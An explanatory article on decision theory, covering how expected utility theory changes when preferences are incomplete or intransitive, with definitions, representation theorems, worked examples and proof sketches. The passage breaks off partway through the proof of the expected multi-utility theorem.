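# Utility theory for incomplete and intransitive preferences

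## What do the axioms of expected utility say, and why would anyone drop one?

Expected utility theory is the standard theory in economics and philosophy of how an agent compares options with uncertain results. It gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and ranks risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability. It rests on a theorem that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1947 set out conditions, or axioms, under which an agent's preferences take this form.

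Two of the axioms concern how an agent ranks options. Completeness requires the agent to rank every pair of options. Transitivity requires an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, to rank X at least as high as Z. Real agents seem to violate both. A student may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and people sometimes prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The theory of incomplete and intransitive preferences studies how much of expected utility theory still holds for such agents.

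### Preference, indifference and gaps

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, weak preference, and define the others from it. An agent weakly prefers X to Y, written X ≿ Y, when it ranks X at least as high as Y. From this come:

- strict preference, X ≻ Y: the agent weakly prefers X to Y and does not weakly prefer Y to X;
- indifference, X ~ Y: the agent weakly prefers each to the other;
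- a preferential gap, X ∥ Y: the agent weakly prefers neither to the other.

Completeness is the axiom that there are no gaps.

The running example is an agent who rates outcomes on two scales and weakly prefers one outcome to another exactly when the first rates at least as high on both. The outcomes are A+ = (5, 1), A = (4, 0) and B = (0, 4). A could be a job with high pay and no free time, B a job with the reverse, and A+ the same job as A on slightly better terms. A+ rates higher than A on both scales, so the agent strictly prefers A+ to A. B rates lower than both A and A+ on the first scale but higher on the second, so the agent has a gap between B and each of the other two.

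From the outside, a gap can look just like indifference, because an agent that has to choose between A and B might toss a coin in either case. The difference appears when someone slightly improves one of the options, which philosophers call sweetening it. Suppose that A+ ≻ A and that the agent is indifferent between A and B. If its preferences are transitive, then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B give A+ ≿ B. The reverse, B ≿ A+, cannot also hold, because together with A ≿ B it would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B, however small the improvement.

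In the example, A+ improves on A, but the agent still ranks it neither above nor below B. A large enough improvement does close this gap. The agent strictly prefers an outcome rated (5, 4) to B, because that outcome equals B on one scale and exceeds it on the other.

The derivation assumed transitivity, so the test is reliable only if preferences are transitive. Someone who overlooks small differences may be indifferent between A and B and also between A+ and B. If they still have no preference after A is slightly sweetened, their attitude may be indifference rather than a gap in their preferences.

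### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of A+ or B. A sure outcome is a lottery that gives one outcome probability 1. Mixing lotteries p and r with weight α on p yields a new lottery, αp + (1 − α)r, which means playing p with probability α and r otherwise.

*Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) gives the modern statement of the expected utility axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Each axiom rules out a recognisable kind of agent.

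Completeness excludes any agent that leaves some pair of lotteries unranked, even two complicated ones that it will never face. Transitivity excludes any agent with cyclic strict preferences. It also excludes an agent with X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z but not X ≿ Z, even if its preferences contain no cycle.

Independence is the axiom that p ≿ q holds exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α above 0 and up to 1. Suppose an agent picks p or q before a coin toss, then gets its pick if the coin lands heads and r if it lands tails. An agent that prefers p to q but picks q here because of what r is violates independence. Many people do something similar in the choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. They take a sure prize over a larger but slightly risky one, then switch to the larger prize when the same large chance of winning nothing is added to both. The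 axiom is appealing because only one branch of a lottery ever happens. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's preferences would satisfy it for literal mixtures of coffee, milk and sugar, where the drinker gets all the ingredients at once.

Continuity, in the form that Hara and colleagues use, requires that if an agent weakly prefers each lottery in one convergent sequence to its counterpart in another, it also weakly prefers the first sequence's limit to the second's. This excludes infinite aversions. Suppose an agent strictly prefers a dollar to nothing, but would rather have nothing than a dollar with any chance of death attached, however small. As the chance of death shrinks towards zero, the agent still prefers nothing at every step, so continuity requires it to weakly prefer nothing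 to the sure dollar. This contradicts its strict preference for the dollar.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes (continuous and bounded, a proviso that matters only when there are infinitely many outcomes) such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q),

where E(u, p) is the average of u under the probabilities in p. To represent preferences is to match them in this way, in both directions and for every pair. Suppose that some other agent, one with complete preferences, has utilities of 10 for A+, 8 for A and 4 for B. An even chance of A+ or B averages 7, so this agent must strictly prefer A for sure. It need not do any sum, or have any number in mind. The utilities are a summary of its rankings.

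One direction of the theorem is nearly obvious, and it shows why a utility function can't represent preferences with gaps or cycles. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive. Preferences that match the order of single numbers are therefore complete and transitive. This means no single function can represent the agent with two scales, since any values for A and B would rank them. If that agent compares lotteries by their average rating on each scale, its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, and fail only completeness. For example, an even chance of A+ or B averages (2.5, 2.5), which leaves a gap with A at (4, 0). The two scales together determine all the agent's preferences, which is the idea behind the multi-utility theorems for incomplete preferences.

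### Weaker forms of transitivity

Transitivity, unlike completeness, has several standard weaker versions. Preferences are quasi-transitive when strict preference is transitive, so that X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z imply X ≻ Z, but indifference need not be. They are acyclic when no chain of strict preferences leads from an option back to itself. Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, which implies acyclicity, but neither converse holds.

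Kotaro Suzumura introduced a different weakening of transitivity in 1976. Preferences are Suzumura consistent when no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one, so cycles of indifference are allowed. Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, show that transitivity implies Suzumura consistency, which in turn implies acyclicity, while quasi-transitivity neither implies Suzumura consistency nor follows from it. Examples with only three options are enough to distinguish all four conditions.

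| Preferences among X, Y and Z | Transitive | Quasi-transitive | Acyclic | Suzumura consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, X ≻ Z | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X ~ Y, Y ~ Z, X ≻ Z | no | yes | yes | no |
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, X ~ Z | no | no | yes | no |
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, X ∥ Z | no | no | yes | yes |
| X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z, Z ≻ X | no | no | no | no |

The pattern X ~ Y, Y ~ Z, X ≻ Z fails Suzumura consistency because the agent weakly prefers Z to Y and Y to X, but strictly prefers X to Z, which completes a cycle. Suppose instead that X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, but the agent neither prefers one of X and Z to the other nor is indifferent between them. There is then no cycle, because no weak preference leads back from Z to X. The agent only lacks the preference for X over Z that transitivity requires.

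That kind of failure requires incomplete preferences, because Bossert and Suzumura prove that complete preferences that are Suzumura consistent are also transitive. Suppose X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z. If Z ≻ X, there would be a closed chain with a strict step, which Suzumura consistency forbids. Completeness then implies X ≿ Z. So Suzumura consistency differs from transitivity only when preferences are incomplete, whereas quasi-transitivity and acyclicity are weaker than transitivity even when preferences are complete.

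Theorists choose among these conditions according to what they want to allow. Hara and colleagues suggest quasi-transitivity when the only problem is that the agent can't perceive small differences, and acyclicity when the agent should at least be able to find a best option in any finite collection. Suzumura consistency is attractive because it is necessary and sufficient for preferences to have a completion, which is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every weak and strict preference the agent already has.

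### Reasons for giving up an axiom

Doubts about completeness are almost as old as the theorem. McCarthy and colleagues quote von Neumann and Morgenstern, who thought it "very dubious" that treating the axiom as valid was an appropriate idealization of reality, or even a convenient one. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann 1962) develops a theory parallel to theirs that does not assume it. Aumann regarded all the axioms as inaccurate descriptions of people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to be. The two-scale agent helps to show why. To rank A against B, it would need an exchange rate between points on the two scales, and its ratings don't supply one. Although the agent could adopt a rate, completeness requires it to have one already.

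The usual case against transitivity begins with perception. In an example from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, a drinker cannot taste the difference between a cup of coffee and the same cup with a tiny bit more sugar, so is indifferent between them. But in a row of such cups, each slightly sweeter than the last, the drinker can strictly prefer the first cup to the final one. Suzumura (2007), in *Coherent Preferences, Existence of an Ordering Extension, and the Rationalizability of Choice*, concludes that transitive indifference would require people to distinguish between things that differ infinitesimally.

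One remedy is to give each option a range on a line instead of a point. *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Conditional Obligation* (Parent 2024) describes preferences of this kind, called interval orders. The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X's range lies wholly above Y's, and is indifferent when the ranges overlap. If X covers 3 to 5, Y covers 2 to 4 and Z covers 1 to 2.5, the agent is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, but strictly prefers X to Z. Indifference is therefore not transitive, although strict preference still is.

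The problem goes further when money is involved. Parent recalls the philosopher Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who can repeatedly accept $10,000 in return for an undetectable increase in pain. Each step looks like a strict improvement, since the money is noticeable and the extra pain is not. If the person would gladly give back all the money at the end to be rid of the pain, the strict preferences form a cycle and so violate even acyclicity.

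Cycles can also arise without any limits on perception, when an agent compares options attribute by attribute. Bossert and Suzumura retell an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which a Mr Jones is choosing among three properties and might prefer one to another if it is better on at least two of cost, space and location. Suppose the properties, from best to worst, rank X, Y, Z on cost, Y, Z, X on space, and Z, X, Y on location. X beats Y on cost and location, Y beats Z on cost and space, and Z beats X on space and location, so this sensible rule produces a cycle.

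If the three counts are replaced with three voters, the same table shows how majority rule can cycle. Group preferences can also be incomplete. Under the Pareto rule, a group weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every member does. This yields transitive preferences with a gap wherever members strictly disagree. The two-scale agent follows the same rule, with scales in place of members. The economist Amartya Sen studied a variant, the Pareto extension rule, which turns every such gap into indifference. Under this rule, A+ ≻ A still holds in the example, but now A+ ~ B and B ~ A, so the preferences are complete but no longer transitive. An observer who assumes there are no gaps can therefore mistake a transitive agent for an intransitive one.

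Some philosophers have rejected transitivity on ethical grounds. Parent's example is Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion very happy people there is some much larger population, with lives barely worth living, whose existence would be better. The argument uses a series of populations, each larger, slightly less happy and seemingly better than the one before. If "better than" is not transitive, the conclusion does not follow from the series. Others, among them Donald Davidson and John Broome, regard transitivity as a conceptual truth, so they cannot avoid the conclusion by rejecting it. Their objection is stronger against cycles of betterness than against Luce's coffee drinker, who cannot taste the difference between cups and makes no claim about which is better.

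### Three separate questions

People arguing over the axioms often conflate three questions: whether numbers can represent certain preferences, whether those preferences are irrational, and whether a capable agent would keep them.

A commenter on *Don't Get Distracted by the Boilerplate*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is a mathematical fact about agents that satisfy the axioms, and does not settle whether any agent should. The theorem's truth is also independent of whether agents that break an axiom would accept bets that are sure to lose.

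Calling an agent irrational requires a normative argument. The best-known candidate is the money pump argument, in which a sequence of offers leaves an agent with something strictly worse, by its own preferences, than something it could have had. The argument depends on premises about how the agent chooses and how far it looks ahead, and no representation theorem provides those premises.

Predictions about whether a capable agent would keep its gaps or cycles depend on what the agent can foresee, whether it can change its own preferences, and whether it would expect the change to be worthwhile. An agent might have a reasonable gap between A and B and close it anyway, because a fixed exchange rate between the two scales makes planning easier. Another might keep a cycle that everyone considers irrational, because nobody ever offers it the trades that would exploit the cycle.

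## Can utility numbers describe preferences over sure outcomes that have gaps or cycles?

Without lotteries, a utility function only has to rank options, giving one a higher number than another exactly when the agent strictly prefers it. The sizes of the differences mean nothing, so the values 3, 2, 1 describe the same preferences as 100, 2, 1.

No such function describes the agent with two scales, even if equal numbers can stand for gaps as well as for indifference. B = (0, 4) would then have the same number as both A+ = (5, 1) and A = (4, 0), so the function would lose the strict preference between A+ and A. The coffee drinker who can't taste a little sugar raises the same problem with indifference in place of gaps. If neighbouring cups have equal numbers, so do the first and last cups, and the function loses the drinker's preference between them.

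### One-way utilities

The simplest repair is to keep a single function but weaken the condition it must meet. A one-way utility, which economists call a Richter-Peleg utility, gives X at least as high a number as Y whenever X ≿ Y, and a higher number whenever X ≻ Y. The converse need not hold. For the agent with two scales, adding the ratings gives a one-way utility, with values of 6 for A+, 4 for A and 4 for B. Doubling the second rating before adding gives another, with values of 7, 4 and 8. Both functions put A+ above A. But the first ties B with A and the second puts B above both A and A+, although the agent is not indifferent between A and B and does not prefer B to either.

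A one-way utility is still useful for choosing. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015) point out in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders* that maximising it always leads to a maximal option, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. Any strictly preferred option would have a higher number. But nobody can recover the preferences from the function. From the values 6, 4 and 4, an observer can infer that the agent does not weakly prefer B to A+, but not whether it strictly prefers A+ to B or has a gap between them.

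Some agents have no one-way utility, even with complete and transitive preferences. Suppose ratings can be any real numbers, and an agent ranks options by the first scale, using the second only to break ties. For each first rating r, a one-way utility would have to give (r, 1) a higher value than (r, 0), leaving an interval between the two values. The intervals for different r could not overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many values of r, so no such utility exists.

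### Filling the gaps one at a time

Ranking options by a one-way utility produces a completion of the agent's preferences. Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 extension theorem implies that all transitive preferences have completions, provided they are reflexive, meaning that the agent weakly prefers every option to itself. For finitely many options, the proof consists of filling the gaps one at a time.

If we fill any gap X ∥ Y by ranking X above Y, transitivity also requires us to rank P at least as high as Q whenever P ≿ X and Y ≿ Q. Two checks show that these additions cause no problems.

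- The enlarged ranking is still transitive. If the step placed P above Q, and the agent already had Q ≿ R, then Y ≿ Q and Q ≿ R give Y ≿ R, so the step also placed P above R. The case with the old preference first is similar. Two additions can't follow one another, because P above Q and then Q above R would require Y ≿ Q and Q ≿ X, hence Y ≿ X, and there was a gap between X and Y.
- Every strict preference survives. Suppose P ≻ Q and the step added the reverse, Q over P. Then Q ≿ X and Y ≿ P, so Y ≿ P ≿ Q ≿ X. This again gives Y ≿ X, which contradicts the gap.

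Each step closes at least one gap and creates no new ones, so the process ends in a completion. With infinitely many options, the usual proof relies on the axiom of choice.

In the example, putting A above B gives the order A+, A, B, while putting B above A+ gives B, A+, A. The theorem guarantees that completions exist, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to adopt one. Over lotteries, it also doesn't guarantee that any completion satisfies independence.

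The completions together contain all the information in the original preferences, because either option in a gap can be ranked above the other. If the agent does not weakly prefer X to Y, then either Y ≻ X or there is a gap between them. In the first case every completion ranks Y above X, and in the second at least one does. So X ≿ Y holds exactly when every completion ranks X at least as high as Y. In order-theoretic terms, a transitive relation is the intersection of its completions. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, trace this result to Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller, who proved it in 1941 for preferences without indifference, and to David Donaldson and John Weymark, who allowed indifference in 1998.

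### Several functions at once

On a finite set, each completion can be turned into a utility function by giving each option a number equal to how many options rank no higher than it. The functions for all the completions form a multi-utility representation, a set of functions such that X ≿ Y exactly when every function gives X at least as high a number as Y.

Often a few completions are enough. In the example, one completion ranks the options A+, A, B from best to worst and gives them the values 3, 2 and 1. Another ranks them B, A+, A and gives them the values 3, 2 and 1 in that order. Both functions put A+ above A, but the first puts B below both and the second puts B above both, so together they reproduce the agent's preferences exactly. The agent's original two scales also do this.

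Another construction works for infinitely many options. For each option Z, take the function that equals 1 on every option the agent weakly prefers to Z, and 0 on the rest. If X ≿ Y, transitivity ensures that X scores 1 wherever Y does. Conversely, if X scores at least as high as Y on every function, then X scores 1 on the function for Y, because Y does, and so X ≿ Y. Even the agent that uses the second scale only to break ties has a representation of this kind, though it has no single utility function. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, describe the requirements for such representations as "surprisingly weak", even when the functions must be continuous, unless the set of functions has to be finite.

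A shopping example shows why requiring a finite number of utility functions is demanding. Each basket holds one or two of three items: apples, bread and cheese. An agent weakly prefers one basket to another exactly when it contains everything in the other. There is a gap between apples-and-bread and cheese alone because neither basket contains the other. A representation therefore needs a function that scores cheese above apples-and-bread, and similarly for the other two pairs. No function can do this for two pairs at once. Apples-and-bread must score at least as high as bread, and apples-and-cheese at least as high as cheese. So if a function scored cheese above apples-and-bread and bread above apples-and-cheese, cheese would have to score higher than itself. The agent therefore needs three functions, and one for each item is enough.

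Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, uses a set of six options with this structure, and an infinite counterpart that no finite number of functions can represent. He also shows that, for preferences without indifference between distinct options, finitely many functions are enough for a countable set of options exactly when the preferences are the intersection of finitely many complete orders. If the set is uncountable, some countable set of options must also be rich enough to separate the others. The tie-breaking agent's preferences meet the first condition, because they are already a single complete order, but they fail the second, so no finite set of functions represents them.

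Preferences have a multi-utility representation exactly when they are reflexive and transitive. The representation is far from unique. For example, adding the sum of the two scales as a third function leaves the represented preferences unchanged. The number of functions therefore doesn't show how many considerations the agent weighs, which is a reason not to read each function as the viewpoint of a different self.

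Some functions in the set are also unsafe to maximise. The first scale gives equal values to (4, 0) and (4, 1), so an agent maximising it could take (4, 0) even though it strictly prefers (4, 1). Alcantud and colleagues correct this by replacing each function v with the functions v + αf, where f is a one-way utility and α is any positive fraction. All the new functions are one-way utilities. They lose no information, because if v gives X a lower value than Y, so does v + αf when α is small enough.

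The correction requires a one-way utility to exist, and it can turn a finite set into an infinite one. For an agent with gaps and a continuous range of options, Alcantud and colleagues prove that no finite set of continuous one-way utilities forms a multi-utility representation. In the example, every function must put (4, 1) above (4, 0). If there were finitely many functions, continuity would make them all put (x, 1) above (4, 0) as well, for some x slightly below 4. But the agent has a gap between those two options for any x below 4, however close.

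One way to remove the arbitrariness is to use every admissible utility function. The preprint *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* (Aryal, 2025) treats each weak preference X ≿ Y as a favourable trade of Y for X, and counts a utility function as admissible if it gives no favourable trade a negative value. For A+, A and B, the admissible functions are those with u(A+) ≥ u(A), whatever the value of B. When there are finitely many options and the preferences are transitive, X is weakly preferred to Y exactly when every admissible function gives X at least as much utility as Y. Each preference contributes one linear inequality, so standard linear programming methods can find admissible utilities, and a newly observed preference adds another inequality.

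The construction does not represent cycles, although the preprint presents it as also suited to intransitive preferences. If X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X, the inequalities make the values of all three options equal, so the cycle becomes indifference.

### Utility with a threshold

The coffee drinker's indifference isn't transitive, so it has no multi-utility representation. Luce instead kept one utility function and added a threshold ε, which a difference in utility must exceed for the agent to notice it. The agent strictly prefers X to Y when u(X) > u(Y) + ε, and is indifferent when the two values differ by ε or less.

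Suppose each gram of sugar lowers the drinker's utility by 1, and the threshold is also 1. Cups with 0, 0.6 and 1.2 grams have utilities of 0, −0.6 and −1.2. The drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, which differ by 0.6, but strictly prefers the first to the third, which differ by 1.2. Preferences of this form are called semiorders, or interval orders if the threshold can vary from option to option.

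This representation predicts that strict preference is transitive. With a constant threshold, it also predicts that nobody can have X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z while being indifferent between some W and each of the three. These preferences would put X more than 2ε above Z, so no W could be within ε of both X and Z. An interval order allows this pattern, since W's range could be wide enough to overlap the other three. But it still rules out having X ≻ Y and X′ ≻ Y′ with no strict preference between members of different pairs, because whichever of X and X′ has the higher lower end would lie above both Y and Y′.

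The two-scale agent violates that last condition. Let B+ = (1, 5). Then A+ ≻ A and B+ ≻ B, but there is a gap between A+ and B and another between B+ and A. So even a variable threshold can't reproduce these strict preferences, because the agent's gaps come from conflicting scales rather than small differences.

Preferences only loosely determine the utilities in a threshold representation. Values of 0, −0.9 and −1.7 would describe the three cups equally well. But the order of these utilities can be recovered from the preferences. The drinker is indifferent between the cups with 0 and 0.6 grams, but strictly prefers only the cup with 0 grams to the one with 1.2 grams, so the 0-gram cup ranks above the 0.6-gram cup. *The transitive core* (Nishimura 2018) turns this comparison into a general rule. X ranks at least as high as Y when every option weakly preferred to X is also weakly preferred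 to Y, and X is weakly preferred to every option that Y is weakly preferred to. The resulting ranking is always transitive, and here it orders the cups from least to most sugar, with the least sugary ranked highest.

A theorist could instead treat the drinker's failure to notice a difference as a gap. The preferences are then transitive, so they have a multi-utility representation, but if the amount of sugar can vary continuously, the functions cannot all be continuous. Palasek (2015) proves in *Continuous Euclidean Embeddings of Incomplete Preferences* that this holds even if the functions only have to reproduce strict preferences, so that X ≻ Y exactly when no function gives X a lower value and at least one gives it a higher value. The drinker strictly prefers an unsweetened cup to any cup with more than 1 gram, so if the functions were all continuous, none could give the unsweetened cup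 a lower value than a cup with exactly 1 gram. But the drinker has no strict preference between those two cups, so every function must give them equal values. The same reasoning applies to cups with 1 and 2 grams, so every function must also give equal values to cups with 0 and 2 grams, although the drinker strictly prefers the unsweetened one.

Palasek concludes that the result severely limits the economic relevance of multi-utility representations. This conclusion seems too strong, since the difficulty disappears with finitely many cups. He also shows that a family of continuous functions reproduces the drinker's strict preferences if strict preference requires every function to give X a higher value.

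### Which preferences have a completion

The two readings of the drinker's attitude also differ in whether a completion exists. If the drinker has gaps between neighbouring cups, ordering the cups by sugar is a completion. If the drinker is indifferent between neighbouring cups, there is no completion. A completion would have to keep the indifference between the first and second cups and between the second and third. That would make the first and third cups equal, which contradicts the strict preference between them.

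Suzumura proved that, in general, preferences have a completion exactly when they are Suzumura consistent. To show that consistency is enough, we add a weak preference for X over Z wherever a chain of weak preferences leads from X to Z. The result is transitive and keeps every strict preference P ≻ Q, because losing one would require a chain from Q back to P, which consistency rules out. We can then fill any remaining gaps using Szpilrajn's theorem.

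Preferences have no completion if they contain a cycle of weak preferences in which at least one is strict. Suppose X ≻ Y, Y ≻ Z and Z ≻ X. A completion would have to rank X above Y and Y above Z, and therefore X above Z, but it would also have to rank Z above X. A one-way utility is also impossible, because it would need u(X) > u(Y) > u(Z) > u(X).

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that preferences with gaps need only be Suzumura consistent, not transitive. His example is a teacher who knows students' marks only as ranges and treats two students as equal in a subject if their ranges for it overlap.

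| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is clearly better at maths and their English marks overlap. The teacher ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann's and Carol's marks overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require Ann to rank above Carol, and Bradley thinks the teacher may draw that conclusion but doesn't have to. These preferences have exactly one completion, with Ann first and the other two tied. They have a one-way utility but no multi-utility representation, because only transitive preferences have one.

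The example is open to question because it depends on the teacher treating Bob and Carol as exactly equal when each is better at something. The two-scale agent would have a gap between them. If the teacher did too, the teacher's only preference would be for Ann over Bob, which is transitive.

### Numbers for cycles

Assigning one number to each option cannot reproduce a strict cycle, but assigning numbers to pairs of options can. Fishburn, who thought the aversion to cyclic preferences was unjustified, describes one such representation, the additive difference representation, for options with several attributes. The agent compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into a score, and prefers the option with the higher total.

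This can describe Mr Jones and his three properties. Suppose he rates each property from 3 (best) to 1 (worst) on cost, space and location, so that X is (3, 1, 2), Y is (2, 3, 1) and Z is (1, 2, 3). Suppose also that a one-point difference scores 1 and a two-point difference scores 1.5, so that larger differences have diminishing impact. Then X beats Y by 1 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5, and Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. If a two-point difference scored 2, all the totals would be zero and he would be indifferent among the three. If it scored 3, the cycle would run the other way.

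A more general method uses sets of utility functions and works even when options have no obvious attributes. *Utility representation of an incomplete and nontransitive preference relation* (Nishimura and Ok, 2016) introduces the maxmin multi-utility representation, which uses a collection of such sets. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in at least one set assigns X at least as much utility as Y. An ordinary multi-utility representation is the special case with only one set.

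Mr Jones's original rule, to prefer whatever is better on at least two counts, already has this form. The functions are his ratings for cost, space and location, and the sets are the three possible pairs of them. A different pair agrees on each preference in his cycle, and no pair agrees on the reverse, so all three preferences are strict. A cycle can therefore arise even though each set is consistent by itself. A gap arises where no set is unanimous in either direction.

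With finitely many options, every reflexive relation has a maxmin representation. For each of the real agent's weak preferences X ≿ Y, we can imagine an agent who has only that preference and a weak preference for each option over itself. The imaginary agent's preferences are transitive, so they have a multi-utility representation, which is a set of utility functions. These sets, one for each of the real agent's weak preferences, together form the maxmin representation.

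Nishimura and Ok's theorem adds that all the functions can be continuous. It applies to every continuous reflexive relation on a compact metric space, such as the cups with between 0 and 10 grams of sugar. Continuity here means that if each option in one sequence is weakly preferred to the matching option in another, and both sequences converge, then the first limit is weakly preferred to the second. In the theorem's dual version, X ≿ Y exactly when every set contains some function that rates X at least as high as Y. Hara and colleagues use the dual version as a coalitional representation for lotteries.

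Every reflexive relation on a finite set has a maxmin representation, so we can't predict anything about an agent's preferences from knowing that it has one. The sets are also not unique, so they are weak evidence about how the agent actually makes comparisons.

*Preference Structures* recovers some predictive content by describing an agent with two relations. The first contains the comparisons the agent is sure about, and is transitive but possibly incomplete. The second records what the agent picks from each pair, and is complete but possibly cyclic. The picks must respect all the sure preferences, including the strict ones. If the agent picks X over Y and is sure that Y is at least as good as Z, it must pick X over Z. The same holds if it is sure that X is at least as good as Y and picks Y over Z.

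For the two-scale agent, these conditions allow some cycles but not others. Let C = (3, 3), which has a gap with both A and B. The agent may pick A over B, B over C and C over A. But if it picks A over B, it must also pick A+ over B, because it is sure that A+ is better than A. Nishimura and Ok prove that every such pair of relations comes from a collection of transitive relations, each of which keeps all the sure preferences. The agent is sure of a comparison when it holds in all of these relations, and may pick X over Y when at least one of them ranks X at least as high as Y.

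An observer sees only the picks, and the same picks can fit different sets of sure preferences. Any complete pattern of picks, even a cyclic one, is compatible with an agent that is sure only that each option is as good as itself. The conditions can rule out a pattern of picks only when there is independent reason to think that the agent finds certain comparisons obvious, as with A+ and A.

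## What does the expected utility theorem become without completeness?

The functions in a multi-utility representation only have to put sure outcomes in the right order, but each must rank lotteries by expected utility, so the sizes of the differences between its values matter once lotteries are included. An agent with incomplete preferences can still have a representation of this kind if its preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity. Continuity is the difficult condition, because versions of it that are equivalent for complete preferences are not equivalent for incomplete ones. The agent is assumed to know all the probabilities, so the sets of probabilities that represent incomplete beliefs are not needed yet.

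### One utility function

Aumann looked for a one-way utility for lotteries, a single function whose expected value respects every strict preference and every indifference. With finitely many outcomes, such a function exists if preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and a weak form of continuity. This form of continuity means that if a lottery giving x with probability p and y otherwise is strictly preferred to z for every p above zero, then z is not strictly preferred to y.

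This excludes an agent who uses the second scale only to break ties. Let x = (1, 0), y = (0, 0) and z = (0, 1). Any lottery between x and y that gives x a positive chance has an expected first rating above zero, so the agent strictly prefers it to z. But the agent strictly prefers z to y, because they tie on the first scale and z rates higher on the second.

For the agent that gives both scales equal standing, the sum of the ratings is still a one-way utility. As with sure outcomes, it is safe to maximise, but it can't be used to tell which pairs of options the agent leaves unranked. For example, it puts an even chance of A+ or B above A, by 5 to 4, although the agent ranks neither above the other.

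The 1962 paper also contained a theorem that was false as stated. In a correction two years later, Aumann showed that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or if a stronger continuity condition replaces the original one.

### A set of utility functions

To recover the preferences exactly, the representation needs a set of functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, proved the central result, now known as the expected multi-utility theorem. It applies when the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as any finite set, or all amounts of money from $0 to $1 million. The theorem is that preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity if and only if there is a non-empty set U of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

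p ≿ q exactly when E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U.

Continuity here means that weak preferences between two convergent sequences of lotteries carry over to their limits, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. When U contains a single function, the preferences are complete and the theorem reduces to the ordinary one. When two functions in U rank a pair of lotteries in opposite ways, the agent has a preferential gap between the lotteries.

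The two scales form such a set for the agent in the running example. Although the agent has a gap between A and B, its preferences precisely limit the chance of B it will accept in return for a chance of A+. An 80% chance of A+ with a 20% chance of B averages (4, 1.6), so the agent strictly prefers this lottery to A = (4, 0). With any higher chance of B, the average on the first scale falls below 4, and there is a gap between the lottery and A.

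### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow with finitely many outcomes. A lottery is then a list of probabilities, and p − q is the list of changes in probability when the agent exchanges q for p. The entries of p − q sum to zero. The proof works by collecting all the differences p − q that the agent regards as favourable, and then finding the utility functions that agree with them.

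**Independence makes only the change matter.** Suppose that p′ ≿ q′ and that p − q = k(p′ − q′) for some k > 0. Let α = 1/(1 + k). Rearranging gives

αp + (1 − α)q′ = αq + (1 − α)p′.

By independence, mixing both sides of p′ ≿ q′ with p gives αp + (1 − α)p′ ≿ αp + (1 − α)q′. The lottery on the right equals αq + (1 − α)p′. Both sides then contain p′ with the same weight, so we can remove it by independence, leaving p ≿ q. Whether the agent weakly prefers p to q therefore depends only on the direction of p − q, not on its size or on the lottery the agent starts with.

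**The favourable changes form a convex cone.** Call a change favourable if it is a positive multiple of some p − q with p ≿ q, and let C be the set of all favourable changes. C contains every positive multiple of its members. It also contains their sums. If p ≿ q and p′ ≿ q′, then independence gives

½p + ½p′ ≿ ½q + ½p′ ≿ ½q + ½q′,

and transitivity joins the two steps. A set with these two properties is a convex cone. Without transitivity, C need not be convex, which is why the coalitional representation needs several sets of functions.

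In the example, let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the changes in the probabilities of A+, A and B. The expected first rating changes by 5d₁ + 4d₂, which equals d₁ − 4d₃ because d₂ = −d₁ − d₃. The expected second rating changes by d₁ + 4d₃. Neither rating falls if and only if d₁ ≥ 4|d₃|, so C is a wedge. Replacing A with A+ lies in the middle of the wedge, because d₃ = 0, and replacing A with B lies outside it.

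**Continuity adds the boundary of the wedge.** If a sequence of favourable changes approaches a limit, the limit is favourable too. To apply the axiom, we can scale the changes down and add them to a lottery that gives every outcome positive probability, so that the results are still lotteries. The change from A to a lottery with an 80% chance of A+ and a 20% chance of B (d₁ = 0.8, d₃ = 0.2) lies on one edge of the wedge.

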